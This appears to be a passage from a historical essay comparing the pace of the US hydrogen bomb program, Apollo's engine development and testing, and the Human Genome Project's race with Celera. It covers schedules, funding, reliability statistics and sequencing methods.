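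A restored phrase shows that the members expected each Super to need several hundred grams of tritium. Reactors made tritium by exposing lithium to neutrons, and a neutron used for tritium could not also make plutonium, which was still scarce. A plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom, so making each gram of tritium meant giving up 70 to 80 grams of plutonium. Wellerstein used this ratio to calculate how many fission bombs the country would have had to give up for each Super.

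| Tritium in each Super | Fission bombs given up |
|---|---|
| 100 grams | 3 |
| 1 kilogram | 32 |
| 5 kilograms | 160 |

The American stockpile was then about 169 bombs. The committee's figure was optimistic, since estimates later rose to one kilogram and then to at least three to five kilograms. At the upper end, building one Super would have meant forgoing nearly as many bombs as the country owned, with no assurance that it would explode. Another restored passage calls for tests that would show, if the deuterium failed to ignite, what "went wrong with the calculations".

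### The old concept fails

In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The staff at Los Alamos were enthusiastic, and the laboratory's theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 that year. Bethe visited around April 1 to defend the advisers' position and met almost universal hostility.

Meanwhile the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked the 1946 calculations on his own initiative, with one assistant, Cornelius Everett, and no high-speed computer. They soon found that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. That summer Ulam and Fermi roughly calculated that the deuterium probably would not keep burning even if ignited. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, a secret history for the Atomic Energy Commission, Bethe (1952) concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong".

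The laboratory nevertheless kept preparing a large fusion experiment for the spring of 1951 in the Pacific. The experiment was meant to show that a fission bomb could ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which few people doubted, but it could not show how to get from there to a Super. The program's money and staff went to the part of the problem that its scientists knew how to solve.

In 1954 the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. One issue was whether he had delayed the hydrogen bomb. Bethe testified that adding people in the year after Truman's decision would have brought no more progress, because they would have had nothing fruitful to work on (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

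### The Teller–Ulam idea and the 20 months after it

By Bethe's account, Teller was desperate by the end of 1950 and was proposing one complicated fix after another. That winter, while thinking about how to improve fission bombs, Ulam had an idea that also proved useful for fusion. Teller changed it in an important way, and the two men signed a report on March 9, 1951. Within about a month, Teller had added the second half of the concept and the physicist Frederic de Hoffmann had checked it. The technical details remain secret, but in general terms the bomb has two separate stages, and a fission bomb in the first sets off the fusion fuel in the second.

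People who had opposed the Super accepted the new concept almost at once. Oppenheimer's advisory committee met in Princeton in June and backed it, and later maintained that it would never have opposed such a proposal in 1949.

From then on the work resembled the wartime projects. Los Alamos began the main calculations in June 1951 and the engineering in October, long before the theory was finished, and so had to change the design repeatedly. In March 1952 the theorists found a problem that required a major redesign, which they completed just in time for a November test. Teller had left the laboratory in the autumn of 1951, after demanding a test date four to six months earlier. Bethe thought a test on Teller's date would very probably have failed. The November test, code-named Mike, succeeded. The device was too heavy to be a practical weapon, and the laboratory planned to have a weapon ready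 by the spring of 1954 that a plane could deliver.

### A missing idea or neglected work

Bethe and Teller, old friends who knew the same facts, disagreed about why the hydrogen bomb had taken so long. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the invention was largely accidental and that harder work probably could not have hastened it. He later compared it to the discovery of fission, which also came from insight rather than hard work. Physicists who had set out before 1939 to release nuclear energy, he argued, would have looked almost anywhere except the branch of chemistry where the answer lay.

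Teller's view appears in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020), which sets the two men's statements side by side. In August 1952 Teller called the invention "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946". At the 1954 hearings he said it was neither great nor brilliant. He thought that if Fermi, Bethe and others had kept working on the problem after the war, one of them would have made the invention and the country would have had the bomb in 1947. In another answer, printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he put the delay at about four years, which would mean late 1948.

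The inventor belittled his invention while his critic called it a stroke of genius, and each man's judgment suited his politics. If the idea was a lucky accident, the Soviet Union had probably not had the same luck, and the United States could safely wait. If any good physicist could have found it, the Soviets might already be ahead.

The record gives Teller some support. Bethe insisted that the work was never really interrupted, but he wrote in his own memorandum that the laboratory cut back large-scale fusion work after the summer of 1947, partly for lack of staff. Two men working without a fast computer did the calculations that discredited the old concept, so a small team could probably have done them years earlier. *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026) reports that Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the design of Mike, thought Ulam had provoked Teller into doing a real calculation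 and that Teller then thought of "something everyone should have known".

But abandoning the Super in 1947 would not have produced its replacement. Bethe argued that more theorists would simply have done more work on the Super and might have learned by the fall of 1949 that it was hopeless.

Bethe also listed three things the program needed besides the idea: a capable team, much better fission bombs and fast computers. Los Alamos did not have good enough fission bombs until 1950 or 1951. If Bethe was right, an idea in 1947 could not have been used for about three years, and the test might have come a year or two sooner than it did, rather than four or five. Bethe had reasons to play down the delay, since he was defending Oppenheimer and the laboratory, but Teller's dates leave no time for improving the fission bombs.

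### Whether the crash effort led to the idea

Eight years of intermittent work had not produced the concept, but it appeared 13 months after Truman's decision. Bethe found it remarkable that the idea came so soon after full-scale work resumed. He also described one way the program had helped. The planners of the Pacific experiment chose one of three possible mechanisms largely by accident, and working on it led the theorists to study the physics that the new concept later used.

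The program contributed less to other parts of the story. Ulam's half of the idea came from his work on fission bombs. The Pacific experiment succeeded on May 8, 1951, after the concept was complete, so its result cannot have inspired the idea, although many writers have said it did.

The effort probably brought the idea forward, mainly by bringing strong theorists back together to work on a problem they had to solve, and then by showing them that their answer was wrong. Bethe thought that despair had driven Teller to an invention he might not have made in calmer conditions. This work was inexpensive, and Bethe later suggested that the government could have ordered more theoretical work in 1949 and postponed any major hardware without losing time.

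### How far computers limited the work

Los Alamos planned the full calculation for the old Super in September 1948 and had nearly finished the mathematics by December 1949. Adequate machines became available only in mid-1952, and by then the best were in use for the new design. If the theorists had needed that calculation to reject the Super, they would have had to wait two more years. Ulam's rough methods were good enough, so slow computers did not delay the discovery of the error for long, though better ones in 1946 might have prevented the error itself.

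Computing power mattered much more after March 1951. A new computer called SEAC began to run in Washington in 1951, and Los Alamos's own MANIAC followed early in 1952. They did in days what had taken weeks on the ENIAC, the best machine of 1948. Bethe wrote that the theoretical work could not have kept its pace without computers that had not existed a year earlier. If the idea had come in 1947, each round of calculation would have taken months, and no amount of money could have bought a faster machine that year.

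### Four more countries

Four other countries went from a fission bomb to a two-stage hydrogen bomb by 1968. They had different starting points, so the table includes the year each began serious work on fusion.

| Country | Fusion work began | First fission test | First two-stage test | Full months between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 16, 1945 | November 1, 1952 | 87 |
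| Soviet Union | 1946 | August 29, 1949 | November 22, 1955 | 74 |
| Britain | 1954 | October 3, 1952 | November 8, 1957 | 61 |
| China | 1960 | October 16, 1964 | December 28, 1966 | 26 |
| France | 1966, with full government support | February 13, 1960 | August 24, 1968 | 102 |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a device with some fusion fuel in August 1953, but an American panel under Bethe judged that fusion supplied no more than 20 percent of its power, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). *Britain's thermonuclear bluff*, published in the London Review of Books in 1992, argued that none of Britain's four tests in 1957 was a true hydrogen bomb. Most later histories accept the November test. Counting from the next one, in April 1958, would make Britain's date five months later.

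The intervals are a poor measure of how hard the second step was. China's was very short, but *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) dates the country's first fusion theory group to December 1960, almost four years before its first fission test. Chinese leaders set up the group at another institute to avoid distracting the atomic bomb designers. Counted from then, the work took six years. France took the longest because its government did not support fusion research until 1966, according to Pierre Billaud, who took part in the French program.

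The time from the idea to the test is a better comparison. It varied much less, and all three countries took no more than two years. The Americans took 20 months. Gorelik dates the Soviet idea, which he credits to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, to 1954, three years after Teller's, and the Soviets tested it in November 1955. The Chinese were still working on failed concepts in the first half of 1965 and tested a successful one by the end of 1966, at most two years later.

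### What it was worth to know that it could be done

After the Mike test, every other country knew that a large hydrogen bomb was possible. The Americans had lacked that assurance in 1950, when their calculations were discouraging. Bethe thought those results would have led nearly any scientist to give up, and he had joined the work that summer hoping to prove the bomb impossible. A Chinese physicist whose design failed in 1964 could be sure that some other design would work.

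That knowledge did not give anyone the idea. In the mid-1960s Chinese researchers got special permission to borrow every foreign newspaper in the Beijing library, including the *New York Times* and *Pravda* back to 1945. They found one useful sentence, which mentioned Teller's "brilliant idea" without explaining it. The team began with a layered design of Soviet origin and took about a year to conclude that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. In 1965 the team returned to that design anyway, and also ruled out a concept much like the old American Super. Photographs of foreign missiles helped a little, because they convinced Zhou Guangzhao, one of the leaders, that the hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle from the atomic bomb.

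Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union. In 1948 he sent a report that described the old Super and contained one ingredient of the later solution. Yakov Zeldovich's group, which was working on the Super, overlooked the ingredient. Gorelik thinks Sakharov's group might have recognized its value, but in March 1949 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet program, refused to let the group's leader see the intelligence. The Soviets did not abandon the Super until late 1953, a year after Mike and more than three years after Ulam's calculations.

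Still, the later programs were faster from start to finish. The United States and the Soviet Union each took about nine or ten years from their first work on fusion, China took six, and Britain a little over three. But British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and all the later programs could use better computers, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from knowing that an answer existed. No other country is known to have found the two-stage concept on its own before Mike, so the later discoveries do not show whether Teller was right that any good group would soon have thought of it. Billaud reports that a tip from a foreign source hastened France's 1968 test.

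## Apollo's growth, testing and reliability, 1961–1972

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Two astronauts landed there on July 20, 1969, a little over eight years later. The hydrogen bomb had required a new idea, but NASA, the American space agency, could start from rockets that already flew. Its engineers had to build much larger ones and test them, and the testing determined most of the schedule.

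### How fast the program could grow

Apollo took several years to reach its peak spending of about 0.4 percent of GDP. NASA's funding rose from $964 million in fiscal year 1961 to $1.67 billion in 1962 and $3.67 billion in 1963, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, and the part set aside for Apollo rose from $1 million to $160 million to $617 million. The table combines figures from *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* and *The Program Management Concept*.

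| | 1960 | Mid-1960s | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA budget | $500 million | $5.2 billion (1965) | 10 times |
| NASA employees | 10,000 | 36,000 (1966) | 3.6 times |
| Contractors' employees | 36,500 | 376,700 (1965) | 10 times |
| Procurement actions | 44,000 | almost 300,000 (1965) | 7 times |

NASA grew mainly by contracting work out to companies, which received 80 to 90 percent of its budget. This rapid growth caused some confusion. Bellcomm, a contractor that advised headquarters, sometimes passed on outdated information, and the field centers lost time correcting it.

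NASA also had to build a center in Houston for the spacecraft and a site in Mississippi for testing rocket stages, and greatly enlarge the launch site in Florida. Construction cost more than $2.2 billion over the decade, and NASA spent 90 percent of that before 1966.

Apollo's funding was large but limited. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, wanted nearly all of NASA's resources for the Moon program. James Webb, NASA's administrator, wanted a broader program, and Holmes left in 1963 after Kennedy sided with Webb. That winter Congress pressed President Johnson to hold NASA's budget below $5 billion.

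Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which puts the total cost at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) links the fall in costs after 1966 to the change from developing and buying equipment to operating it. By then NASA had bought most of the equipment it needed but still had to test it.

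### An engine begun early and a route chosen late

Work on the F-1, the engine that lifted the Moon rocket, began before Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. The Air Force asked for an engine with a million pounds of thrust in 1955, according to NASA's *Stages to Saturn*, and Rocketdyne tested full-size parts in 1957 and 1958. NASA signed its own contract in January 1959. On April 6, 1961, seven weeks before Kennedy's speech, a full-size thrust chamber reached 1.64 million pounds of thrust.

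NASA did not qualify the engine for crewed flights until September 1966, 92 months after signing the contract. If the agency had signed only when Kennedy spoke, and the intervals between later steps had stayed the same, the landing would have come 28 months later, in November 1971. A program in a hurry would probably have made up some of that delay, but the eight years from speech to landing still understate how long the work took.

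NASA did not choose its route to the Moon until July 1962, 14 months after Kennedy's speech. Engineers had argued over whether to land one huge ship directly, assemble a ship in Earth orbit, or leave the main ship circling the Moon while a small lander went down. NASA chose the small lander. The argument cost little money, and a larger budget would not have settled it. Work on the F-1 engine continued in the meantime because every plan needed a very large rocket. Grumman won the contract to build the lander in November 1962, and the first one flew, without a crew, in January 1968.

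### Combustion instability in the F-1

The F-1 engine burned about three tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The injector, a metal plate about a meter wide, sprayed the two liquids into the combustion chamber through thousands of small holes. Uneven burning could start a pressure wave circling the chamber, and the wave disturbed the burning further, which strengthened the wave. Engineers call this combustion instability. In the F-1 the wave went around roughly 500 times a second, and in some designs its pressure swings were larger than the average chamber pressure.

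According to *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993), Rocketdyne fired the injector 44 times between January 1959 and May 1960, and combustion became unstable on its own in 20 of those firings. The engineers then tried enlarging the injector from a smaller engine, the H-1, but that also failed. On June 28, 1962, instability destroyed an entire F-1.

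Two more engines had blown up by the following January, when Holmes asked whether it was time to start on a backup. The engineers persuaded him that a second project would take effort away from the first. Apollo therefore had only one engine design for its first stage, and a failure to fix it would have stopped the program. The Manhattan Project's managers, by contrast, had paid for several ways of making fissile material at once.

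The effort to repair the F-1 engine tested many injector designs in parallel. From October 1962, Rocketdyne's Project First tested 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, copper walls that divide the face of the injector into compartments. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts 210 injector designs, but that is the number of possible combinations, 14 times 15. Oefelein and Yang's test counts cover only about 30 combinations, one of which accounts for 1,307 firings. Project First ran about 2,000 full-scale tests, or more than 40 a month for four years, out of roughly 3,200 in the F-1's development.

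The engineers needed so many firings because they could not predict from theory which design would work. Wernher von Braun, whose center in Huntsville, Alabama, was responsible for the rocket, wrote in November 1962 that researchers still could not explain the process after ten years of work. A fix that worked on one engine usually failed on another.

Larger fuel holes and baffles helped most. The larger holes slowed the fuel and made bigger drops, so most of the burning moved away from the injector, where it had strengthened the waves. The baffles damped the waves near the injector plate, and no injector without them ever recovered from a disturbance by itself.

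To check a design, the engineers set off a small bomb inside the running engine. The charge held less than a gram of powder, but it produced a pressure spike about as large as the average chamber pressure. In early tests an instability could last more than 1.6 seconds, which was dangerously long. The final design recovered in less than a tenth of a second. The bomb let the engineers trigger an instability whenever they liked and time the recovery, instead of running hundreds of firings and waiting for a rare one to occur.

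NASA approved the flight version of the F-1's injector in January 1965, two and a half years after the June 1962 explosion. In 1967 a Rocketdyne executive, William Brennan, said the causes of instability were "still not completely understood", but GPS Daily's *Solving combustion instability and saving Americas first trips to the Moon* reports that 65 F-1s flew on 13 rockets without any instability.

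More test stands might have shortened those two and a half years somewhat. Rocketdyne used at most five engine stands at its California site, and a new double stand there did not open until October 1964. But the engineers chose each change after seeing the results of the previous one, so some of the work would still have had to be done in sequence.

### Flying every stage at once

The Saturn V, the Moon rocket, had three stages. Von Braun's team had always tested rockets by flying the first stage with dummy stages on top, then adding a live second stage, then a third, and finally the spacecraft.

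George Mueller, who succeeded Holmes in September 1963, came from the Air Force's missile programs, where engineers had begun to fly every stage live from the first launch. He concluded that step-by-step testing could not meet the deadline or fit the budget. In his memorandum of October 31, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), he told the centers that the first Saturn V should fly with all stages live and a complete spacecraft, an approach that became known as "all-up" testing. A crew could fly after two successful flights, although the official schedule would still list the seventh flight as the first with a crew.

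One of von Braun's managers remembered "shock and incredulity" among the senior staff in Huntsville, but Mueller had good engineering arguments. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun recalled that a rocket with water ballast in place of its upper stages would be shorter than the real one and behave differently in the air. Full-size tanks filled with real fuel would solve that, and then there was little reason not to burn the fuel. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, added that crews would have had to rebuild the launch site for each version of the rocket.

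The table compares the earlier expectations with the actual flights. The first row comes from NASA's account of its usual practice, and the other two come from von Braun's memory.

| Milestone | Saturn V flight expected earlier | Actual flight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch of the complete rocket and spacecraft | 4th | 1st | 3 |
| First crew | 11th at the earliest | 3rd | 8 |
| First landing | about 17th | 6th | 11 |

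All-up testing itself removed only the three flights in the first row. NASA could drop the others because the early launches went well enough for managers to skip planned steps. In 1963, managers could not have counted on those launches going so well.

The Saturn V first flew in November 1967. On Mueller's schedule, with flights two or three months apart, it would have made its 17th flight around October 1970. At the pace NASA kept up to the landing, about one flight every four months, the 17th would have come around March 1973. Dropping eleven flights therefore saved roughly 15 to 44 months, if von Braun's figure of 17 is right.

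Some of the problems appeared on the ground instead of in flight. Mueller had scheduled the first launch for January 1967, and it came ten months late. Staff preparing the rocket in Florida listed 1,200 problems that March. In June workers had to take the stacked rocket apart after inspectors found flawed welds in another second stage of the same type. The countdown rehearsal took three weeks instead of one. The rocket flew on November 9, and everything worked.

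### How many tests a reliability claim needs

Mueller's rule of two successful flights before a crew gave very little statistical evidence. Suppose a rocket works with probability R on each flight, and the flights are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If Rⁿ is below 5 percent, a rocket with reliability R would rarely have such a clean record, so an engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true reliability is higher. Solving for n gives

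n = ln(0.05) / ln(R).

For R = 0.99 this is about 298.1, so the engineer needs 299 tests without a failure. The table also shows a weaker standard of 50 percent confidence.

| Reliability claimed | Failure-free tests for 50% confidence | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 29 |
| 95% | 14 | 59 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 |

Two perfect flights show with 95 percent confidence only that a rocket is at least 22 percent reliable. The ten uncrewed flights that von Braun had expected would have raised that figure to 74 percent if all had succeeded. NASA's goal for the Saturn V was 99 percent, which would have taken 299 perfect flights to show, or 50 years at one flight every two months. Flight tests could reveal design faults but could not have proved that the rocket met the goal.

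The second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, was not a success even by Mueller's standard. The rocket shook badly, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit. Engineers traced the faults and tested the repairs on the ground, and in December NASA sent a crew around the Moon on the third Saturn V.

NASA engineers estimated a rocket's reliability by giving each part a probability of working, such as 0.9999998, and multiplying the probabilities together. A rocket with about 50,000 essential parts of that quality would just reach 99 percent reliability. The Saturn V had millions of parts, so the engineers duplicated some of them to let the rocket survive a failure. Proving a reliability of 0.9999998 by counting failures alone would take about 15 million tests of that one part without a failure. The figures must therefore have rested partly on tests under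 harsher conditions than flight and on judgment about what those tests meant.

Engines were easier to test than whole rockets because a stand could fire them repeatedly. Rocketdyne ran 703 full-thrust tests of the final F-1 design. If none had failed, they would support a reliability of 99.6 percent for one engine and 97.9 percent for all five on a rocket. Supporting 99 percent for all five would have taken 1,491 firings without a failure. Several stands can share the firings, so the time needed depends partly on money. Launches are harder to run in parallel because each one uses up an entire rocket, and engineers want to study one flight before risking the next.

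The Saturn V never lost a payload bound for the Moon, but the spacecraft were slightly less reliable. Six of the seven crews NASA sent to land there did so. The exception was Apollo 13 in April 1970, when an oxygen tank burst on the way and the astronauts used the lander as a lifeboat.

### The fire and the cost of haste

On January 27, 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. They were to make the first crewed Apollo flight the next month. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the hatch inward against the pressure.

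NASA and the manufacturer, North American Aviation, replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds. They also filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the pad. The first Apollo crew flew on October 11, 1968, a little over 20 months after the fire.

Haste probably contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. The review board found poor design, workmanship and quality control in the spacecraft, and North American had been building it while NASA was still changing it. But NASA had also used pure oxygen in its two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini, because it kept the cabin simple and light, so a slower program might have used it too.

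The fire did not delay the landing by a full 20 months, because other work was also late. Without the fire, astronauts could have tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit in 1967, but a flight to the Moon had to wait for the Saturn V, which first flew that November, and a landing also required the lander. The lander was still behind schedule in the summer of 1968, which is one reason the crew that flew that December circled the Moon without one. The fire had also forced changes to the lander's materials, so the two delays were partly connected. The fire could plausibly have delayed the landing by some months, but the dates are not enough to establish this.

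According to NASA, its November 1967 plan allowed for a landing in late 1969 after many other flights. A serious problem on any of them could have made the agency miss the deadline. As flights succeeded, managers saved time by skipping some of the later ones.

### Returning to the Moon

The United States is trying to land astronauts on the Moon again through the Artemis program. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026), Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society dates the program's start to a 2017 presidential directive and expects it to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028. Apollo reached its first landing in three fewer years and had cost about $290 billion by then, in 2025 dollars. Dreier blames Artemis's slower pace largely on flat funding, whereas Apollo's funding surged early, when engineers had the hardest problems to solve. He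 also notes that the totals are not directly comparable, because Artemis can use launch sites and commercial rockets that NASA lacked in 1961. NASA has about 14,000 employees, after about one in five left in 2025.

In February 2026 NASA added a test flight before the first Artemis landing, whereas Mueller had removed flights from Apollo's schedule. Artemis III, which was to have been that landing, will now test meeting and docking with commercial landers. It will take four astronauts to low Earth orbit, according to NASA (2026), much as Apollo 9 took a lander there in March 1969, four months before the first Apollo landing. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported in October that the mission was on track for mid-2027.

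NASA's Artemis program has two landers in development, from SpaceX and Blue Origin, whereas Apollo had only Grumman's. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will choose between them only when testing shows which is better.

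## The Human Genome Project, Celera and faster sequencing machines, 1990–2003

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 but, unlike Apollo, became a race only in its eighth year. The United States planned to spend about $3 billion over 15 years, with partners in several other countries, to find the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters (A, C, G and T) in human DNA. By early 1998, halfway through the schedule, laboratories had read less than 5 percent of the sequence, according to *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001). Better machines, competition and more money followed, and in June 2000 the public project and a private rival, Celera, both announced drafts of nearly all of it.

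### Reading DNA in short pieces

Laboratories read DNA with a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published in 1977. They copied a fragment many times and stopped each copy at a random letter, which produced copies of every length. By the late 1980s, a dye in one of four colors identified the last letter of each copy. An electric field pulled the copies through a gel, and the shorter ones moved faster, so a detector recorded the colors in the order of the letters. Long copies that differ by a single letter travel at almost the same speed and blur together. One run, or "read", therefore gives only about 500 to 750 letters, while a human chromosome has tens or hundreds of millions.

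To get around this, laboratories break many copies of the DNA at random places, read the pieces, and have a computer join those that overlap. They call this shotgun sequencing. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a later review, compares it to a jigsaw puzzle in which pieces fit if they share a run of letters.

Random pieces cover some places many times and miss others. Suppose a laboratory makes N reads of length L from a genome of length G. Each read misses a given letter with probability 1 − L/G, so all N miss it with probability (1 − L/G)ᴺ. This is very close to e⁻ᶜ, where c = NL/G is the "coverage", the average number of times the laboratory reads each letter.

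| Coverage | Share of letters missed | Letters missed out of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | 14% | 406 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 20 million |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 136,000 |

Going from fivefold to tenfold coverage doubles the amount of sequencing but adds less than 1% of the genome, so a laboratory that accepts gaps can get most of the sequence with half the work.

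The formula does not account for repeats, which make up more than half of the human genome but only about 3 percent of the fruit fly's. If a repeat is longer than a read, the computer cannot determine which copy a read came from and may join two distant parts of the genome.

### Map first, or all at once

The public project dealt with repeats by cutting the genome into pieces of 100,000 to 200,000 letters. Its laboratories grew each piece in bacteria, worked out where it belonged on the chromosomes, and then shotgunned it separately. Repeats elsewhere in the genome could no longer cause errors when the computer reassembled the piece. The method also let about twenty centers in six countries divide up the work.

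The centers built the map while they were sequencing, which meant choosing pieces that overlapped more than necessary. The pieces they had sequenced by October 2000 added up to 4.26 billion letters, well over the length of the genome. The project accepted this waste because waiting for a complete map would have delayed the draft.

Celera skipped the map and shotgun-sequenced the whole genome at once. It read both ends of fragments about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters long. If the two ends of a fragment lay on either side of a repeat, the computer could use their approximate distance apart and the directions they faced to put the pieces in order without reading the repeat.

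J. Craig Venter, who led Celera, had used whole-genome shotgun sequencing in 1995 on a bacterium with 1.8 million letters of DNA. When James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed the method for humans in 1997, other genome scientists objected that repeated sequences would cause errors and make the genome expensive to finish. Skipping the mapping step would also save little money, because mapping cost only about 1 percent of the total. Myers joined Celera, which tested the method on the 120 million letters of the fruit fly genome before turning to human DNA.

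### What the capillary machines changed

Celera's plan depended on a new instrument, the ABI Prism 3700, which the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer developed in early 1998. Staff had to load older sequencers' gel slabs by hand, and neighboring lanes were easy to mix up. The new machine loaded samples automatically, drawing each into its own thin glass tube, or capillary. It could run around the clock, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project. Venter and colleagues estimated that it needed about 15 minutes of attention a day.

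Weitzman (2001) reports in *The Celera paper* that Celera ran 300 of these machines and produced 175,000 reads a day. Each machine produced about 580 reads, or 320,000 letters, a day. Tending each one took 15 minutes a day, so all 300 took about 75 hours, or roughly ten people's shifts. The whole production line, including DNA preparation, had about 65 staff.

The public centers began installing new machines in June 1999, and in eight months their output rose about eightfold, to nearly seven million samples a month, more than Celera produced. By June 2000 they were reading 1,000 letters a second, enough to cover the genome once in less than six weeks. They had also hired people, so the machines do not account for all of the increase.

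In 1998 the world's laboratories could finish about 90 million letters a year, at roughly 50 cents each. At that rate the genome's three billion letters would have taken 33 years but cost only about $1.5 billion. Because many laboratories can read different parts of a genome at the same time, a government willing to spend as it had on Apollo could probably have obtained the sequence years earlier with the older machines, if it could have trained enough people to run them. The project chose to wait for cheaper methods. In 1995 its scientists had debated producing a quick draft and decided it was premature, partly because sequencing methods were still changing fast and they wanted the cost to fall.

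### How the rivalry changed the schedule

Venter's plan became public in May 1998. BioWorld reported that Perkin-Elmer would invest $200 million to sequence the genome in three years, sell the data and patent some of the genes. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for the public project's work at the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. The day after the company's launch, the Trust doubled its commitment from a sixth of the genome to a third, adding £110 million over seven years, according to the Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998).

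In March 1999 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American part of the project, awarded $81.6 million to three university centers. NHGRI reported that the Wellcome Trust made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next 12 months.

| Plan | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | none planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | end of 2001 | end of 2003 |
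| March 1999 | spring 2000 | end of 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Historians generally give Celera much of the credit for the faster schedule. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes the public project responding to the company by asking for more money and putting a rough draft first. The IBM Center for The Business of Government writes that NHGRI's director, Francis Collins, "reoriented HGP in dramatic fashion". According to Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule*, the project's leaders said at the time that they had moved up the draft's date because the pilot phase had gone so well, though some researchers credited the race with Celera.

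NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) explains that the 2003 target came out of a year and a half of planning. The planning therefore began about a year before anyone had heard of Celera. The decision to publish a draft first looks more like a response to the company. The project had rejected that idea in 1995, and its scientists later listed commercial plans for private databases among the reasons for reviving it. So Celera probably brought the draft forward by a year or more but had less effect on when the sequence was finished.

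### How late most of the sequence came

The project reported its progress in releases such as NHGRI's *Human Genome Will Be Defined by Spring* (1999) and the Sanger Centre's *Two-thirds of Human Genome Given to Researchers Worldwide* (2000). A draft sequence has more gaps and errors than a "finished" one, which has no avoidable gaps and at most one error in 10,000 letters.

| Date | Share of the genome | Quality |
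|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 | under 5% | finished |
| October 1998 | 6% | finished |
| March 1999 | 15% | finished, by the pilot projects |
| September 1999 | 25% | mixed |
| March 2000 | 67% | mostly draft |
| June 2000 | 85% | draft, with 24% finished |
| October 2000 | about 94% | draft, with just over 25% finished |
| April 2003 | 99% of the regions containing genes | finished |

The public centers produced more than 60 percent of their sequence in the six months before the June 2000 announcement, according to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000). The draft cost about $300 million worldwide, a tenth of the original budget. The earlier years had gone into useful work on maps, the genomes of yeast and a roundworm, and better methods, but the human sequence had hardly advanced.

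Celera sequenced human DNA from September 8, 1999, to June 17, 2000. According to the book chapter *The Meaning of the Life Script*, its program finished a first assembly on June 25, three days after Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, assembled the public draft with his own program. Celera and the public project announced their results at the White House on June 26 and published their analyses in February 2001.

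The two teams used similar machines but different methods, and they reached a draft within days of each other. So the whole-genome shotgun probably did not make reading the DNA much faster. It did let Celera do the job with a small production staff and without a worldwide consortium, although the company also had the consortium's data.

The public project took almost three more years to turn the draft into a finished sequence. Finishing is slower than drafting because staff have to examine each gap or doubtful stretch and choose an experiment to resolve it. The capillary machines did little to speed up this work, so it limited the project's pace once reading was fast. NHGRI (2003) reported that the finished sequence covered 99 percent of the gene-containing regions at 99.99 percent accuracy.

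The project's goal excluded about a tenth of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches such as the centers of chromosomes, because that DNA would not grow in bacteria. More laboratories using the same method could not have read it. Another consortium published the first complete human genome in 2022, using newer instruments that read many thousands of letters at a time.

### How much Celera owed to the public data

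Celera first planned to read the genome ten times over, but it stopped at 5.1 times and added public data, which the Human Genome Project released within 24 hours of assembly. The public data saved Celera about 26 million reads, which would have taken five months at 175,000 reads a day or nine months at the company's actual average pace.

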